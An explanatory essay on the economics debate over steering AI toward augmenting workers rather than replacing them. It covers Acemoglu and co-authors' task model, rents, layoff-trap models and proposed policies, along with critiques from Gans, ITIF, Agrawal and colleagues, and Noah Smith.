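# Can policy steer AI toward augmenting workers rather than replacing them?

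## What it means for a technology to augment or replace workers

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do work that employers used to pay people to do, and it can also help people do work they couldn't do before. The balance between these uses will affect wages, employment and how national income is split between workers and the owners of machines. Some economists, including Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), think governments can and should influence that balance. They favor steering, which means using policy to change which kinds of technology firms invent and adopt, rather than to speed up or slow down technology as a whole. Critics doubt that anyone can pick the right technology in advance, and some would rather let AI develop freely and redistribute the income.

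Much of this argument depends on the meaning of "augment" and "replace", which often are not opposites. In public debate, augmenting workers means making them more capable or more valuable. These effects don't always occur together, because a tool may double what a worker gets done in a day and still leave that worker poorer.

### Work as a set of tasks

Economists who study this question mostly use the task model. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives its current form. A task is a unit of work that produces part of a good or service. Making a smartphone, for example, takes design, chip manufacture, assembly, quality control, bookkeeping, advertising and delivery. For each task, a firm compares the cost of having a person do it (the hourly wage divided by what the person gets done in an hour) with the cost of using a machine, and picks the cheaper. If no machine can do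 the task, people keep it whatever their wage.

A new technology can change the demand for labor in three ways. Automation lets machines or software do tasks that people did before, which takes work away from somebody. Economists call this the displacement effect. Automation also lowers costs, so firms produce more and need more of everything they still use, including people for the remaining tasks. This is the productivity effect. A technology can also create new tasks in which people have the advantage, as radiography created the work of radiologists. This is the reinstatement effect, which brings people back into parts of production that automation had been emptying.

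The balance among these three effects can shift over time. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo used US industry data to trace the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

### A worked example

Take an economy with an output of 100, in which people do 60% of the tasks and earn 60% of the income. Total wages are 60. Now let machines take over some of the work, so that people do 55% of the tasks and earn 55% of the income. The pie has to grow for workers merely to stand still:

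0.55 × new output = 60, so new output = 60 / 0.55 ≈ 109.1

Total wages therefore rise only if output rises by more than 9.1%. If output grows by 5%, total wages fall to 57.75. If it grows by 15%, they rise to 63.25. In both cases the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers, falls by five percentage points.

Suppose next that the same wave of technology creates enough new tasks to bring people's share back to 60%. Total pay then grows in proportion to output, so the 5% growth that left workers worse off in the previous example raises their total pay to 63. This total does not show which workers gain, and a displaced machinist may not be the person who fills the new job.

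One simplification in these numbers is that the share of tasks equals the share of income, which holds exactly only if spending on a task stays constant when its price falls. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that tasks are gross complements, meaning that when a task gets cheaper, demand for it rises too little to keep spending on it constant. Under that assumption, the labor share falls by somewhat less than five points.

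The other simplification matters more, because it concerns where the extra 9.1% of output would come from. At the break-even point the owners of machines earn 49.1 instead of 40, so at an unchanged rate of return the economy needs about 23% more machinery. Acemoglu and his co-authors assume that firms can get as many machines as they want at a constant cost, that markets are competitive and that doubling all inputs doubles output. Under those assumptions firms always invest enough to pass the threshold, and automation always raises the average wage. The increase is larger when the machines are cheaper. If they do the five points of newly automated work for 10% less than people did, the average wage rises by just under 1%; if they do it for 30% less, it rises by about 3%. Automation is no longer guaranteed to raise the average wage where capital is scarce or employers can hold pay down. The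 model also leaves out time, so it can't be used to estimate how long the investment takes.

### So-so automation

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it displaces workers but saves very little. Suppose an electrician costs $2.00 for each meter of cable installed. A robot that does the work for $1.90 displaces the electrician just as one that does it for $0.50 would, but the first saves 5% of the cost and the second saves 75%. Those savings make buildings cheaper and support work elsewhere. The standard examples of so-so automation, repeated in MIT Sloan's explainer, are self-checkout kiosks and automated telephone service. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) point out in *Rebalancing AI* that a checkout kiosk largely shifts the scanning to the customer. They contrast kiosks with early car manufacturing, which automated many tasks but expanded so fast that the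 oil, steel and chemical industries also hired more workers.

This is why Acemoglu worries less about very powerful AI than about mediocre AI. *How 'Meh' AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that he most fears companies cutting jobs while productivity barely changes.

Some workers can also lose a lot even when the average wage rises. In the task model, automation cuts a group's real wage when that group did most of the automated tasks, its members cannot easily move into work that other people do, and the cost savings are small. Displaced workers who can move compete for other people's jobs and spread the wage losses, so automating mid-level work can lower wages for the lowest-paid workers.

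Acemoglu and colleagues fitted the model to 500 groups of American workers and simulated automation that hits only high-school dropouts and raises the economy's overall productivity by 1%. In the simulation, dropouts' wages fell by about 22%, while those of college graduates rose by 8%. In the same model, automation accounts for 55% of the divergence in wages between groups from 1980 to 2016, but it added only about 4.4% to the average wage. The model's ranking of technologies is probably more reliable than these percentages, because the model predicts total average wage growth of 23% for years in which actual wages grew by about 5%, and it leaves some 82% of the shift in demand between groups unexplained.

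### Five kinds of technology

Some tools that people loosely call augmenting create work, while others make it less valuable. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) sort technologies into five categories to distinguish them. They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

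| Category | What it does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand stripper | Can rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes machines better at tasks they already do | Lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Can rise or fall | Little change |
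| Automating | Gives workers' tasks to machines | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-leveling | Lets less expert workers do tasks once reserved for experts | Pulse oximeter, a clip-on device that reads blood oxygen | Rises for entrants, may fall for incumbents | Can rise or fall |
| Task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Ethernet, fiber optics, lighting that senses who is in the room | Rises | Rises |

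A cable stripper helps electricians and replaces none of them, but it can still lower their pay by reducing the price of wiring. The size of the price drop depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another when relative prices change. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu and colleagues at one point use a value of 0.5 for tasks. At that value, if every electrician installs 10% more cable per hour, the price has to fall by about 17% before customers will buy it all, so an hour of an electrician's work brings in about 9% less. Customers gain, and so do workers in other trades, because their services are now relatively scarce. If demand for wiring responds strongly to price, electricians earn more instead.

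Economists often use "labor-augmenting" in a stricter sense, for a technology that makes each worker as productive as several workers in every task at once. Workers fare better under this kind of technology because they can also take over tasks from others. In the simulations, a gain across all tasks raises high-school dropouts' wages by about 2% for each 1% increase in overall productivity, whereas a gain confined to their existing tasks lowers their wages by about 2%. Both effects are small next to the 22% loss from automation. Acemoglu and his co-authors warn against using "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase because it covers cases that push wages in opposite directions.

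The two works differ on the capital-augmenting row. In *Tasks at work*, better machines in tasks that machines already do, such as new inventory software in place of old, raise everybody's wages. The 2026 essay lists the effect as "ambiguous". The difference comes from the essay's example, a better cable stripper. An electrician still uses the tool and does more wiring with it, so here too the falling price of wiring can push down the electrician's wage.

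How automation affects workers depends heavily on which tasks it takes over. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated typing and retyping, but struck in 2023 partly over AI, which threatens the storytelling they are paid for. The cable-installing robot is the harsher kind of automation because it makes a trained skill obsolete, and that skill will be worth little in the installer's next job.

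Expertise-leveling technology, which lets people with less training do a job, helps some workers and can hurt others. Before the pulse oximeter, checking a patient's blood oxygen required someone to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyze it and a doctor or nurse to read the result. Now one medical technician does it. This helps the technician, but it is less clear that it helps the others unless they move on to harder cases. Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect when they made knowledge of the streets unnecessary. They opened driving to many people who wanted the work, while the earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018.

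Only task-creating technology is labeled "unambiguously pro-worker", because it adds demand for expertise without reducing the value of anyone else's. A faster cable stripper increases the supply of the same service, which can lower its price. Fiber optics and occupancy sensors gave electricians new kinds of work, so their hours were spread over more services and no single price had to fall. David Autor and other co-authors estimated that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 held specialties that did not exist in 1940. Data scientist, for example, a title that dates from around 2008, accounted for 246,000 jobs in 2024, at median pay of $113,000.

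Whether work counts as a new task depends on whether it requires scarce expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but Acemoglu and his co-authors consider these closer to more work than to new work, because almost anyone can learn them quickly, which holds down pay. The claim that new tasks help workers is also partly true by definition, since "new tasks" means work in which people have the advantage. It is harder to decide whether an actual product creates such tasks, as critics of steering stress. Schneider Electric's AI assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. It may let them take on problems they could not handle before, or it may also let novices compete with veterans. Acemoglu and his co-authors expect it to raise wages but acknowledge that no data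 yet show whether it does.

### Invention, adoption and use

Policy could act at three different points, and people who argue about steering often slide from one to another.

Policy could change what developers invent. AI gives them an unusually wide choice. *The Wrong Kind of AI* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats it as a platform on which developers can build automation or new tasks for people. The 2026 essay describes three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides an untrained person through a repair step by step, which would make the mechanic's training worthless. Another advises trained mechanics on difficult faults. The third prepares them to service spacecraft, a field with few existing workers to undercut. All three could use much the same underlying AI, and a developer has to decide which to build.

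Policy could change which of the available tools firms adopt. Electronic health records existed well before 2009, but in that year only about one American hospital in ten had them. Congress then passed a law that paid hospitals to install them and penalized those that did not, and within a decade nearly all had done so.

Policy could also change how employers use a tool once they have it. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that gives cleaners task-by-task advice and checks the finished job by camera. Amazon Flex is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use similar technology. They call only Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker, because its makers designed it to support the worker's own judgment. But they concede that an employer might find it more profitable to run it the way Amazon runs Flex.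 A subsidy for inventing such tools would not prevent that.

Four policy tools come up most often in this debate. Taxes could make hiring and training a person as cheap at the margin as buying software for the same job. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that the American tax code does not do this now. Public research money could pay for tools that private developers neglect, and the US government already spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Government purchasing could create a market for tools that support nurses and teachers, since government insurance pays for 43% of American health spending and public budgets cover 92% of spending on schools. Liability rules, which determine who pays when a machine's decision harms someone, could make it expensive for a firm to leave a qualified person out of that decision.

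## The case for steering: why markets may build too much replacement

Automation that lowers costs usually helps an economy, so economists who favor steering have to explain why profit-seeking firms would build too much of it. These economists point to market failures, cases in which choices that are profitable for each firm leave people as a whole worse off. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson object to the mix of tools, not to automation in general. They argue that too many tools do existing work slightly more cheaply and too few create new work for people.

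Part of the argument is historical. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson ask whether new technology naturally makes most people better off. The British textile industry suggests that this can take a long time. Weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, according to a 2026 essay by Acemoglu and colleagues, while the mills hired children and unmarried women for low-paid work. Wages recovered later, when railways, new kinds of manufacturing and office work created new tasks. In the United States, new work between 1940 and 1980 included many skilled factory and office jobs. After 1980 it appeared mostly in professional, technical and managerial occupations, which few displaced machinists or clerks could enter. Labor's share of value added in manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. This history gives good reason to think that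 the balance between replacing work and creating it can change, but not that a government can change it on purpose.

The other part is technical. A tool that replaces an expert has to be right almost every time, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes, while one that advises an expert can be useful despite many flaws, as a stethoscope is to a doctor. Since AI learns from examples and can handle cases that no rules cover, Acemoglu and his co-authors think that in most expert work it will do better as an adviser than as a substitute. If they are right, we need to explain why firms are passing up something valuable.

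### Is the market really building too little?

The three economists admit that the evidence on this point is thin. They write that "no authoritative estimates exist" of where AI investment is going, and that their reading rests on anecdote. They call their view that firms are not adopting pro-worker tools even where these would be profitable an "informal assessment". In the version of the essay that the Brookings Institution published, they write that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment" in such tools, but in the working-paper version Acemoglu and colleagues write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment". Acemoglu was firmer at the launch, where he said that AI could create many new tasks but that "this is not the direction that AI is going", according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026).

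One of the essay's examples both supports and weakens the case for steering. A Chinese delivery platform noticed that couriers with hearing impairments were getting worse reviews because they had to telephone customers. In 2024 it added a chatbot that turned speech into text and back, and the gap in reviews closed. The tool was cheap and made workers more valuable, but a private company built it without any steering.

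Acemoglu and his co-authors also list explanations other than skewed incentives for the shortage of pro-worker tools they believe exists. The tools may be technically harder to build than they think, or less profitable. Workers may not want to learn them. Firms may expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, to make such tools obsolete within a few years. The three doubted in February 2026 that AGI was close. That judgment matters because a firm that correctly expects AGI soon makes no mistake by skipping the tools. Without a measurement of the shortage, the case for steering has to rest on reasons to expect that private incentives are skewed.

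### Automating jobs that pay well

Some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Economists call the difference a rent. It can come from union bargaining, licensing rules, or an employer who pays above the going rate so that people work hard and stay. Higher pay for a scarce skill or dangerous work is not a rent.

Rents can make automation profitable when it is wasteful. Suppose a welder earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 in the next best job, and a robot can do an hour of the same work for $24. The firm saves $3 by buying the robot, and the welder loses the $7 rent. Together they are $4 worse off. This is a loss of real output, because the economy now spends $24 on machinery to free an hour of labor that produces only $20 elsewhere. If the robot cost $18, the firm would save $9 and the welder would still lose $7, for a net gain of only $2. Firms also save more by automating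 a $27 job than a $20 job that is otherwise the same, so they tend to automate high-rent work first.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States, and estimated the share of each group's tasks that automation had taken over. Nobody records this share directly, so they inferred it from the part of the decline in each industry's labor share associated with its use of robots, specialized machinery and software, and assigned the losses to people in routine jobs.

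Their first test compares workers within a group. The lowest-paid members probably earn no rents, so automation should hurt them only by lowering the group's general wage. Better-paid members should also lose their rents, so their wages should fall further. For every additional 10 percentage points of tasks automated, wages in the lower part of a group fell by about 16% relative to less exposed groups, while wages between the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25% to 30%. At the very top, wages fell about as much as at the bottom, which fits the theory if some of the best-paid tasks could not be automated.

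A second test uses the kinds of jobs the exposed groups left. They moved out of jobs that paid unusually well for people like them, jobs whose holders lose the most pay after a layoff, and jobs that people rarely quit. People quit good jobs less often, so quit rates help separate rents from extra pay for unpleasant work. Across the tests, the jobs that machines took over paid 19% to 45% more than the workers' alternatives, with a central estimate of 35%.

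Acemoglu and Restrepo then put that 35% into a model of the whole economy. Cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60% to 90% of this, leaving a gain of 0.3% to 1.3%. Under their central estimate, automation raised the average real wage by 0.5%, compared with 4.5% had there been no loss of rents. Automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups, close to the estimate in *Tasks at work*, and about a fifth of that effect comes from lost rents.

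The evidence that automation took well-paid jobs is stronger than the evidence that the resulting wage losses wiped out the gains. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no figures on cost savings for most technologies, so they applied a 30% estimate from industrial robots in manufacturing to all of them. Roughly, if a job pays $135 and the worker's alternative pays $100, a machine that is 30% cheaper saves about $40 while the worker loses $35, so almost none of the gain is left. A machine that is 50% cheaper saves about $67, and the worker's loss cancels only about half of that.

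The result also depends on rigid pay. If the welder could offer to work for $23, the firm would not buy the $24 robot and there would be no waste. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat rents as fixed and argue that workers' movement out of high-rent jobs supports this assumption. Their data end in 2016, before generative AI. They also found what they call suggestive evidence that the effect weakened over time, as one would expect if firms automated the highest-rent jobs first.

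Rents could push firms away from pro-worker tools as well as toward automation. A tool that makes a team more essential also lets the team ask for more pay, and managers fighting a union may prefer tools that make workers less essential. AI monitoring can also reduce rents, since a manager who can watch every keystroke has less need to motivate workers with good pay. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite a call-center company in Colombia whose cameras in employees' homes flag eating at the desk or looking at a phone.

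*The Turing Trap*, by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), makes an earlier version of the case that centers on bargaining power. It argues that as machines become better substitutes for people, workers lose economic and political power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. When AI augments workers instead, they keep the power to insist on a share of what it produces. Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation creates far more value in total, because it leads to new products and abilities. But the people choosing the technology may prefer automation if it gives them a larger share of a smaller total.

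### What developers sell and what they admire

Rents affect which tools firms buy. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model takes inventions as given, and firms only choose which to use. The argument extends to which tools get invented only if developers build what their customers want. Acemoglu and his co-authors think developers do, and that developers also have their own reasons to stay with automation.

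Leading AI companies have built their sales teams, products and expertise around selling automation software to other businesses, which makes more of the same the easiest thing to build next. Economists call this path dependence. A tool that needs years of development with nurses or electricians looks risky next to one that is ready for the market and expected to cut payroll. Start-ups may not fill the gap, because many of them build on the big companies' platforms and hope to sell to those companies or be bought by them. Acemoglu also blames the large developers' reliance on digital advertising, in an essay reported in IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026).

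This is plausible, but the essay supports it by describing how the companies earn money and doesn't compare the tools they fund with the ones they turn down. According to the essay, the market should correct part of the problem in the long run if pro-worker tools really are more profitable. This would happen more slowly in a concentrated industry, where a few companies can buy their challengers.

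The third influence is what AI researchers admire. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether its answers could pass for a person's, and Brynjolfsson argues that imitating people has been the field's goal, openly or not, ever since. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In another tradition, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider hoped in 1960 for a partnership in which people and computers would think together in ways that neither could manage alone. In the Axios article *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI*, Acemoglu says that the AI community never embraced such ideas and that a "replacing humans agenda" took hold instead.

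Researchers, funding agencies and company founders choose projects partly for prestige, so an ideal can bias research even without a failure in the market for the finished tools. It is harder to see why the bias would last once money is at stake, because a rival who ignored the ideal and built the most profitable tools ought to win customers. The argument from ideology is therefore incomplete without the others. It is strongest if concentration keeps rivals out, or if much of the benefit of a pro-worker tool goes to people who don't pay for it.

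### Layoffs that shrink other firms' sales

Two theoretical papers from 2026 derive a market failure from the fact that laid-off workers are also customers. Unlike the argument from rents, this one applies even when AI is very good at the work and no worker earns a rent.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of identical firms. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same work for $30, so a firm saves $70 by replacing the worker. The worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry $35 in sales. With seven firms, the one that made the cut loses $5 of those sales and its rivals together lose $30.

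Automation also gets harder as it spreads. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the next task climbs steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until that cost equals its own net saving:

Each firm alone: $70 − $5 = $65, so it automates 65% of tasks

All firms together: $70 − $35 = $35, so they would automate 35%

Profit per job position is about $6.10 higher at 35% automation than with no automation, but only $1.60 higher at 65%. Both workers and owners would prefer 35%, yet no firm gains by stopping there alone, since it would give up the savings from automating further and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs. Understanding the problem does not help the firms, and neither does promising to hold back, because each would do better by breaking the promise. With a very large number of firms, each automates 70% of its tasks, twice the best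 rate. A monopolist would choose 35%, because all the lost sales would be its own.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on others, $30 in this example. They find that retraining and giving workers company shares would help but not fully solve the problem, and that a tax on profits or a universal basic income would leave the rate of automation unchanged. If displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs than before, firms would automate too little, and the tax should become a subsidy. They think this unlikely, since past studies found that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses of pay.

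The numbers above are illustrations, not estimates. As evidence that firms are heading this way, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to layoffs such as those at the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and credited AI. These layoffs are evidence that firms are replacing people, but not that the lost pay is hurting other firms' sales. In the basic model, the industry's output is also fixed, so weaker spending lowers prices. The model's losses include profits and wages but leave out what buyers save from those lower prices. Owners also spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits there, the excess replacement shrinks but does not disappear.

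In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) use the same link between pay and sales but get two possible outcomes instead of one. They model firms in one region, such as law offices and design studios, that all already have AI. A firm can keep a team of specialists, whose salaries it must pay even when business is bad, or let AI do most of the work and pay for what it uses. The team does better work and needs less AI per dollar of sales, so the firm keeps more of each dollar.

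Suppose a firm with a team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales but pays $30 in salaries, while a firm without a team keeps 60 cents and pays no salaries. The team is worth keeping if sales are above $100. Also suppose that clients from outside the region spend $90 at each firm, and that workers spend two-thirds of their pay at local firms.

| | Sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit without a team |
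|---|---|---|---|
| All firms keep teams | $110 | $69 | $66 |
| All firms automate | $90 | $51 | $54 |

Both situations are stable, because no firm gains by switching alone. But each firm earns $69 when all of them keep their teams and $54 when all of them automate. Banerjee and Wang call this automation defensive, because firms cut their staff to survive in a market that other firms' cuts have made smaller. Falling wages don't necessarily help the region recover, since they make teams cheaper but also reduce what workers can spend.

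Here a temporary measure could be enough. Firms that automate would pay firms that keep teams, and the payments would stop once the teams were back. California has a similar system for carmakers, in which those that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. Banerjee and Wang find that when very few teams are left, rebuilding them can cost more than it is worth, and the best policy is then to let automation go ahead.

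This result depends on people still adding more to the value of the work than to its cost. If AI working alone did the job just as well for the same usage fee, there would be no reason to keep the team, whatever the market's size. Part of the region's loss is a gain elsewhere, because the fees go to an AI supplier outside the region. Banerjee and Wang's region shares its interest rate with the rest of the country, so it cannot cut the rate when spending is weak. A national central bank could cut its rate, which is one reason to be careful about applying the result to a whole economy.

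### The nine proposals

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson end their essay with nine policy directions but do not sort them, as the table does, by whether they act on invention or only on adoption.

| Proposal | What it involves | Where it would act |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to favor tools that support nurses and teachers | Adoption, and invention if the orders are large |
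| Expertise in government | Create a federal AI team to advise other agencies | Neither directly; it supports the rest |
| Research grants | Fund work on how AI and people can cooperate | Invention |
| Competitions | Offer prizes instead of buying to a fixed specification | Invention |
| Tax reform | Tax hiring and training at the same marginal rate as equipment and software | Adoption |
| Antitrust | Block mergers and pricing that shut out new business models | Invention |
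| Worker voice | Give workers a say, and limit untested or intrusive uses | Mainly adoption and use |
| Ownership of expertise | Give people rights over work that companies use to train AI | Invention, by raising the cost of copying experts |
| Looser licensing | Let nurse practitioners and others do more with better tools | Adoption |

The policies that act only on adoption could still affect invention if developers respond to what customers want. Acemoglu and his co-authors assume that developers do.

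These proposals only loosely match the market failures. None of the nine is a tax on automated tasks, the remedy Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive. Equal tax rates would remove one advantage of machines, but the rents that some jobs carry would still give firms a reason to automate them. Looser licensing would encourage expertise-leveling, which the essay does not count as clearly pro-worker. The competitions would need a government willing to let most entrants fail. China tolerates that in the industries it supports, but the three economists are not sure American politics would.

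They don't propose a way to change what AI researchers admire because, they say, they are economists and not philosophers. At the launch, Acemoglu said that steering would not work if government had to do it alone, and that industry researchers would have to change their priorities.

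## The case against steering: nobody can pick the right technology in advance

Most critics of steering accept that technology has no fixed course. For example, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, agreed in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that powerful companies choose the direction of technology, and he worried about how they make those choices. But he doubted that so-so automation would be common. Installing AI means reorganizing the work around it, so he thought firms would do it only where the gains are large. The evidence on rents weakens that argument, because a firm can profit by using a machine to avoid paying a high wage, even if the machine saves the economy nothing.

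His larger objection is to the policy conclusion drawn from this. A government that wants to favor pro-worker tools has to be able to recognize them, preferably before anyone builds them.

### Expertise is valuable because it is scarce

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's 2026 essay defines a pro-worker technology as one that expands what workers can do and also makes their expertise more valuable. Gans challenges this definition. Expertise, in Autor's own account, is a capability that few people have, so a tool that gives it to more people may lower its price. Gans's example is schooling. People who could read and write earned a premium when few others could, but that premium disappeared once schools taught everybody. Universal education therefore levels expertise, and by the essay's standard its effect on workers would be mixed. Gans doubts that anyone, including the three economists, believes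 this.

Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this. They write that expertise must be scarce to be worth much. They compare school crossing guards, who earn about $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000 for basically the same job in the sky. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days. They also write that a technology can fail their test and still be good for society. On that reading, universal schooling was well worth it, even though some literate clerks lost their wage premium.

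This makes the definition consistent but much less useful, because a government can't use the test to decide what to support if a tool can fail it and still deserve support. The three economists refuse to call ride-hailing pro-worker, while noting that millions of people took up the work because they preferred it to their alternatives. Even the category that clearly passes the test depends on timing. Within a few years, the mechanics whom their imaginary tool trains to work on spacecraft will be incumbents themselves, and the next version will expose them to new competitors. Acemoglu and his co-authors say this worries them less, because most people dislike competition. Gans has the stronger argument here, since experienced aircraft mechanics dislike competition too, and the three economists call their fear of competition from novices "not frivolous".

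The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, rejects the idea that displacement counts against a tool. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) argues that if fewer electricians can install the same cable, the others can produce something else, and that many jobs are bad enough that people would be better off without them. It cites surveys in which cashiers, hand packers and telemarketers report low satisfaction. It also cites government figures showing that about 66% of displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years had found new ones, and that most of those back in full-time work earned at least as much as before. The other third were without work, though some had presumably retired. The point about bad jobs is a fair criticism of a definition that looks only at market value, but it fits the record less well, because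 Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the groups most exposed to automation moved out of jobs that people rarely quit.

Gans also complains that the proposals don't follow from a diagnosis. Economists decided that fossil fuels were a problem because nobody was paying for the pollution, and he wants to know what harm the market is failing to price here. The essay does discuss market failures, but he finds it hard to connect them to its "laundry list" of policies. His complaint is fair to the essay but not to the wider literature. The wage losses in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model and the lost sales in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's are specific harms that an automating firm does not pay for, though neither pair has measured the harm from AI. Steering also doesn't have to rest on an unpriced harm. In the model in *Steering Technological Progress*, steering is more beneficial when the safety net is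 less efficient, because helping workers that way then costs more.

### One worker's automation is another's opportunity

Three years earlier, Gans and two Toronto colleagues had challenged the distinction between automating and augmenting. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) responded to Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu, who want AI researchers to stop using human performance as their target. It argued that a machine that copies one group's rare skill can open that group's job to many more people. The three made the same case to scientists in *Do we want less automation?* (2023), writing that automating tasks and augmenting labor "are not polar opposites".

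Their model adapts one of Acemoglu's. A product needs equal amounts of two tasks, one that takes a rare skill and one that anybody can do. Suppose a specialist spends an hour on each and makes one unit worth $100. Other workers are too slow at the skilled task to be worth hiring, so they earn $30 an hour elsewhere, or $60 in the same two hours. Then suppose AI can do the skilled task for $20 a unit. Each worker can spend both hours on the common task, enough for two units, but splitting the job between a person and a machine wastes 30% of the effort, so each worker makes 1.4 units.

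1.4 units × ($100 − $20) = $112 per worker

With two ordinary workers for every specialist, the three together earn $336, up from at most $220. Everyone earns more, even though the specialist no longer earns a premium. In Acemoglu's version, every worker already has the skill, so the AI doesn't open the job to anyone new, and pay falls if the AI is expensive or if dividing the job wastes a lot.

The favorable result depends on customers buying more than four times as much at the same price. If the price fell by 20%, and the cost of the AI fell in proportion, each worker would earn about $90, still a large gain for ordinary workers but a loss for a specialist who used to earn $100. The result also depends on a supplier selling the AI cheaply. If the AI cost $57 a unit instead of $20, each worker would be left with about $60, which ordinary workers could earn without it. Agrawal and his co-authors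 say it is an open question whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains. Specialists can lose even if no firm buys the AI, because employers can threaten to buy it to bargain down their pay.

The best real example is ride-hailing. Phone maps made less valuable the street knowledge that London taxi drivers spent three or four years acquiring, but by 2023 more than ten times as many Americans drove for Uber as had worked as professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, when there were roughly 200,000. In a software-support call center, AI that suggested replies greatly improved the work of the newest and weakest agents but did little for the best. Machine translation raised exports by sellers on eBay by 17.5%. The three economists expect something similar in medicine if AI can diagnose, because the United States has about 760,000 physicians and surgeons but 3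 million registered nurses, many of whom could do more if diagnosis were not a barrier.

Critics of steering also point to augmenting technologies that hurt some workers. Computers and the internet are augmentation by the usual definition, because they did things no person could do. But they raised the pay of educated people and squeezed workers in the middle of the wage distribution.

These cases show that one tool can automate one person's work and augment another's, but they are weaker evidence that workers as a group benefit. The call-center result concerns productivity, not pay, and the medical one is a forecast. The model also assumes that people keep doing the ordinary task. Acemoglu and his co-authors point out that driverless taxis are spreading across American cities, so the work that phone maps opened to millions of drivers may not last.

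Agrawal and colleagues don't reject the idea of a better direction. They end by advising engineers to find the skills that earn outsized incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from them. A government could follow that advice too, and more easily than Acemoglu's, because public statistics already show which occupations are highly paid. It would still be hard to predict how much of the gain new entrants to those occupations would keep.

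### Does history contain a menu of technologies?

In his Noahpinion review of Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress*, the economics writer Noah Smith disputes the historical evidence for steering. Acemoglu and Johnson blame textile machinery for stagnant wages in early industrial Britain. Smith replies that Chinese garment workers later used descendants of the same machines while their wages soared, and that incomes in Bangladesh, which specializes in clothing, have tripled since 1990. He also cites estimates by the historian Nicholas Crafts that British real wages rose by about 12% and output per worker by about 16% between 1770 and 1820. If those figures are right, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, not because machines reduced workers' share of output.

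The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In the task model, automation raises the demand for labor if output expands enough, and a country that sews clothes for the whole world expands its output enormously. The average wage could also grow modestly even as weavers' earnings collapsed. Smith makes a stronger point when he asks how Acemoglu and Johnson decide which technologies created work. They credit the telegraph with new jobs and blame modern communications for sending jobs abroad, though the two technologies do much the same thing. Their theory can't be tested if the only evidence that a technology replaced workers is that wages later stagnated.

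Smith also disputes the best-known modern evidence, a 2020 study in which Acemoglu and Restrepo linked industrial robots to lower employment and wages. He lists studies from Canada, Spain and Japan in which firms or industries that adopted robots employed more people. But Acemoglu and Restrepo studied local labor markets, and a firm with robots may grow by taking customers from rivals that then lay people off. Mann and Püttmann, whose study is also on Smith's list, did examine local markets and found that automation patents are associated with more jobs there, though not in every area. The effect of robots on total employment is therefore in dispute, which makes it harder to justify taxing or discouraging them.

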